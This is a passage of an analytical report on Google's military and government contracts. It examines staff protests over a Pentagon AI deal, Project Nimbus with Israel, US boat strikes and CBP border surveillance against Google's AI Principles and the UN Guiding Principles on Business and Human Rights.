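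Turner is the only source for what happened to the proposal inside Google. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed the Pentagon deal less than four weeks after his message to Hassabis. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. Few chief executives would have answered an unsolicited proposal from a research scientist.

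### Departures and the union bid

Turner left Google on 9 June. The only other person he knew of who had left over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said that "management has lost its moral compass". Liguori left in October. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she had stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's work for Israel and to the race to deploy AI agents in general.

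There is no public evidence that Dean's exit in August was a fourth case, though it looks like one. He left to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He told the New York Times that he would have more freedom there to pursue scientific discoveries. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind at the same time and became its chairman. Insiders who spoke to Fortune (2026) did cite a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", along with delayed models and other departures, as reasons for low morale at DeepMind.

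Some employees in London took a more formal route through two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, which asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's roughly 1,000 UK staff. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in May that the request was at a very early stage and that Google valued "constructive dialogue with employees". Google does not appear to have announced a decision since. Recognition would make staff harder for management to ignore, but statutory bargaining in the UK covers pay, hours and holidays, so the unions would have no right to a say over military customers.

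Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who stayed at DeepMind, published an essay titled "Trust is not Governance". Turner cites it as independently reaching the same conclusion he did, that Hassabis's say in Google's decisions had produced too little. Hassabis had told his biographer that he once wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but later decided to build "real trust" with Google's leaders instead. Hassabis has some reason to doubt formal structures, since the ethics board met only once. But staff cannot judge what private influence achieves if they learn about a contract from the news.

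### Whether feedback has to change anything

Google's leaders can hear an objection and decide against it without breaking the promise of "feedback mechanisms", and the signatories were a small fraction of the workforce. Google may also never have had employees in mind when it made the promise. Its *Progress Report* uses "feedback" mainly for comments from users, which Google collects to improve its products.

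Even so, a mechanism should give objections some chance of affecting the decision. At the least, people should be able to object beforehand, and someone with authority should consider and answer their objections. On the participants' accounts, Google did poorly by this standard. Managers told employees that the deal would not happen, policy staff never gave Turner an assessment, and Walker replied only after the signing. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network since 2018, which made it harder for staff to organise.

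People affected by a classified system are unlikely to know that Gemini was involved, so they would not know to complain to Google. But the Pentagon can reportedly have Google's filters adjusted on request.

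## International law and human rights: US strikes, Israel and immigration enforcement

The law of armed conflict binds states and the people who fight in wars, and human rights treaties bind governments. A software company can therefore supply an army that breaks international law without breaking any of these rules itself. Its executives could in theory be prosecuted for assisting a war crime, but courts have almost never considered whether supplying software counts as assistance. Judging Google's sales against its promise to align with international law and human rights therefore requires a standard written for businesses. The obvious one is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and Google says it follows.

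Under the voluntary Guiding Principles, companies should assess their actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what they find, track the results and tell people what they have done. In a letter to Google, the digital rights group EFF (2024) cited Principle 13, under which companies should reduce harms linked to their business relationships even if they did not contribute to those harms directly. Companies should take extra care in armed conflicts because the likely harms are graver. They must also continue the assessment after the sale. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights said in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) that if the risk of misuse grows, "the company needs to react accordingly".

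A company can sell to an army at war and still meet this standard, but it must know enough about the customer to recognise a serious risk and have some way of responding to it.

### The boat strikes and the meaning of "lawful"

The classified amendment reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", and the US government decides in the first instance what is lawful. For example, it considers its attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs lawful, but many jurists do not.

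The US military began attacking boats near Venezuela in September 2025 and later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. Turse's *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (2026) reports that the strikes killed 227 people in the first year. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, has defended the strikes in a legal opinion. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) ridicules the opinion, arguing that it makes killing easier to justify the less of a threat the crews pose.

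The dispute is largely about whether an armed conflict exists. In a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger, but outside war, human rights law allows a state to kill a suspect only when necessary to protect life. Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026) argue in *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* that the administration has unlawfully extended military force into law enforcement. Sarah Harrison goes further in an article for Lawfare (2026), calling the strikes murder under US law and crimes against humanity under international law. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urges Congress to use the annual defence bill to end what she calls extrajudicial killings. Legal challenges were under way by mid-2026, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*.

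International law forbids attacking shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, even in war. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second strike on the survivors of one attack after taking advice from the top lawyer of the Joint Special Operations Command. Google promised both human oversight and respect for international law, but this strike shows that human oversight does not guarantee that a customer will respect the law.

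No public evidence ties Gemini to the boat strikes or to the US war with Iran. Pentagon staff got Gemini only in December 2025, so it probably played no part in the earliest strikes, but the strikes continued in May and June. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring because the relevant networks are secret. According to Turner, even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, his company's model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

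Suppose an officer asked Gemini to rank boats by how likely they were to be carrying drugs, so that a commander could choose which to attack. Government lawyers consider the strikes lawful, so the request would fall within the reported terms. International law would limit the request only if those lawyers thought it did. The commander would make the final choice, so the Pentagon could say that a human had exercised appropriate oversight. If a safety filter blocked the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to help adjust the filter.

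The Guiding Principles would have Google judge a risk, which is a more modest task than overruling the Justice Department on the law of war. Google could fairly say that a company has no business doing the latter. When Google signed, the strikes had been public knowledge for almost eight months, and Turner had cited them to colleagues in February as an example of what the Pentagon considered lawful. Google could have excluded lethal operations whose legality was in serious dispute, or at least asked the Pentagon to tell it about them. The reported terms include neither provision. On the broad reading, this is hard to reconcile with a promise about *international* law.

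### What Google knew about Project Nimbus

Google had accepted a similar limit in Israel five years earlier. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Google signed the contract four years before making the 2025 commitment, so the signing could not have broken it. Whether Google kept the commitment depends on how it has behaved since making it, given what it already knew.

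In January 2021, three months before winning its cloud contract with Israel, Google assessed the deal in a confidential report that The Intercept obtained and described in May 2025. Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software. It could not restrict which services or data the government moved to its cloud, and customers could do anything that did not violate the laws that applied to them. Israel would have exclusive legal jurisdiction. The report warned that Google's services could be linked to human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and that this could harm Google's reputation.

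Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google staff recommended seeking further assurances from Israel. It is unclear whether Google obtained any. By 2022 it was offering its full set of cloud AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Google expected the Israeli data centre to bring in up to $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

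Google carried out due diligence before signing, and did it rather well, so the headline of the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* is a little unfair. But Google then accepted terms that left it little chance to act on the findings or keep checking. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the institute, told The Intercept that this "flies against the whole idea of due diligence".

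More of the terms came out in October 2025, when +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. According to their article, which The Wire republished, the companies are not allowed to suspend or restrict Israel's use of the services, even if Israel violates their terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy penalties if they did. The companies also had to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israel's data and forbade them to disclose the order. They would do so by paying Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39).

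Google called the accusations false. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract". What a customer requests in a tender may differ from what a supplier signs, but the reporters say the leak included a finalised version of the contract. Google would not tell them which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

Microsoft was freer to act than Google. In September 2025 it stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the military was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and reportedly lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms.

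### Google's conduct after February 2025

Google may find it hard to leave Nimbus. The contract runs for an initial seven years and, according to one internal report, could last 23 years in total, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". Google could still have pressed Israel for information or commissioned an outside review. The case for doing so had grown stronger since 2021. By early 2026, the Gaza Health Ministry had counted more than 71,000 Palestinian dead, and a UN commission of inquiry had accused Israel of genocide, which Israel denies.

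In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders considered a proposal for an independent audit of how Google checks whether customers' military and surveillance uses contribute to human rights harms in conflict zones. The proposal cited Nimbus. Alphabet's board recommended voting against it. According to The Intercept, the board cited the Guiding Principles and Google's AI Principles as reasons no further oversight was needed.

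That argument makes it harder for Google to claim that the 2025 commitment covers only its own product launches. The board relied on the AI Principles to refuse an audit of how customers use Google's products, so it evidently considered the principles relevant to customers' conduct.

EFF applied the revised principles to Nimbus in April 2026 and found no meaningful action by Google. The company had repeatedly promised to answer EFF's 2024 questions but had not. EFF conceded that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for every company, but called it "willful blindness" to wait for such proof when the risks were well documented. It asked Google to publish an independent human rights assessment and to commit to restricting services where it found a credible risk of serious harm. The leaked terms would probably allow Google to publish the assessment but not to restrict services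 in this way.

Some employees tried to raise the matter internally. Sofia Liguori, who later resigned over Google's military work, asked to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting after returning from maternity leave in August 2025. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels and found that Google deleted links containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. Google made one concession in November 2026, when it told its UK staff that it would not enforce a clause against former employees who criticise the company.

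Google defends Nimbus by saying it is not meant for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence. Its internal documents partly support this. They describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, with classified work left to a second contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite. That may well be the intended scope of Nimbus, but Google would have trouble finding out whether its customers keep to it.

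Google also says its Acceptable Use Policy applies, and the policy forbids violating other people's legal rights. But staff who assessed the policy in a second internal report were apparently thinking of illegal content such as viruses, and saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break it. They also noted that any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be resolved in Israel's favour.

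### The complaint about Gemini and drone footage

The most specific allegation about Gemini and the Israeli military concerns conduct under the 2018 version of the AI Principles. In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that Google had misled investors by breaking the principles. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the internal documents attached to the complaint. In July 2024 someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google to help make Gemini better at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the complainant calls a military contractor. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the customer later said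 the problem had resolved itself.

Google replied that it had given standard help-desk answers to an account spending less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful usage". The Post notes that Google's video analysis service gives customers 1,000 free minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute for tracking objects. At those rates, $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage a month. The comparison is rough because that service is a different product from Gemini, but 39 hours would be enough to test a system and far too little to support a war. Google's claim about the scale of use is plausible, but it doesn't explain why support staff helped with a request to recognise soldiers when the old principles still restricted work on weapons and surveillance.

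Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* recounts reports that Google gave Israeli forces greater access to its AI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The same dividing line applies here, so the reports, if true, count against Google's record under the 2018 bans. No published document appears to show a specific use of Gemini by Israeli forces since February 2025, although Israeli security sources told +972 that the army had used the Nimbus infrastructure extensively.

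### Google's cloud at the US border

US immigration agencies often buy Google's services through intermediaries. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was getting Google Cloud through a reseller, ThunderCat Technology, by 2020, for projects that included surveillance towers made by Anduril, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told employees at the time that Google was not working on immigration enforcement at the southern border and said CBP had confirmed this.

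Five years later that assurance no longer held. The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025) describes a plan to upgrade 50 older towers in Arizona so that their cameras can detect people and vehicles without constant human monitoring. IBM and a smaller company, Equitus, supply the detection software. Google is not known to have built the AI that spots migrants, but CBP's Google Cloud platform, MAGE, collects the resulting data and hosts the Equitus tool.

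Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, seems to be a smaller customer. It reportedly spent about $530,000 on Google cloud products in a month when it spent $25 million on Amazon's. In November 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Google was also hosting a CBP app that uses facial recognition to identify immigrants and tells local police whether to contact ICE (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google accused of enabling immigrant surveillance and censorship of ICE-tracking apps*, 2025).

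Opposition among Google employees grew in early 2026 after federal agents shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. No public evidence connects Google's services to the shootings. By 6 February, more than 900 employees had signed a petition calling on Google to cut its ties with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE and CBP, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). The petition, which later passed 1,000 signatures, also asked Google to disclose all its contracts with the agencies. HCAMag's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company’s links to ICE* reports that the company had not publicly responded in detail.

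The critics argue that even generic services can support surveillance and raids. The towers' surveillance also covers people who live near the border, whatever their immigration status. Dave Maass of EFF told The Intercept that government auditors had found that CBP's tower programme failed all six key privacy requirements they examined.

### Whether "available to anyone" is due diligence

According to Townhall, a Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the department uses "basic cloud infrastructure services" that anyone can buy. Jim Kelly, an executive at Google's public-sector business, gave The Intercept a similar answer about the towers, saying that Google Cloud "is not on the contract" and that customers can use its standard products "much like they might use a mobile network".

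This argument has some merit. Immigration enforcement is a legitimate function of government, and any large agency needs computers and storage. Kelly said CBP has used Google Cloud for translation, which may well help migrants. Nobody expects a phone company to investigate every subscriber. Google could also argue that its AI Principles do not cover plain data storage, but that argument would be harder to make about a platform that hosts AI surveillance software.

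But Kelly and the spokesperson described the product, while due diligence is about the customer and the likely use. Principle 13 has no exception for standard products or for sales through a reseller. The use of a reseller might explain why Google did not notice a small purchase, but it cannot explain a failure to look into the tower project after reporters had sent Google questions about it.

The comparison with a mobile network is also weaker than it sounds, because a phone company can disconnect a customer. CBP's system needs a continuing connection to Google's cloud, so Google probably has more power to stop a particular use of it than it has on the Pentagon's isolated networks. It is therefore more reasonable to expect Google to check how CBP uses the system.

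A better answer would include whether anyone at Google had assessed the tower project and what they concluded about privacy. Google could have reviewed the project and still supported it, for example on the condition that CBP met the six privacy requirements. It may have done a review without publishing it, but the fact that anyone can buy a service is not evidence that it did.
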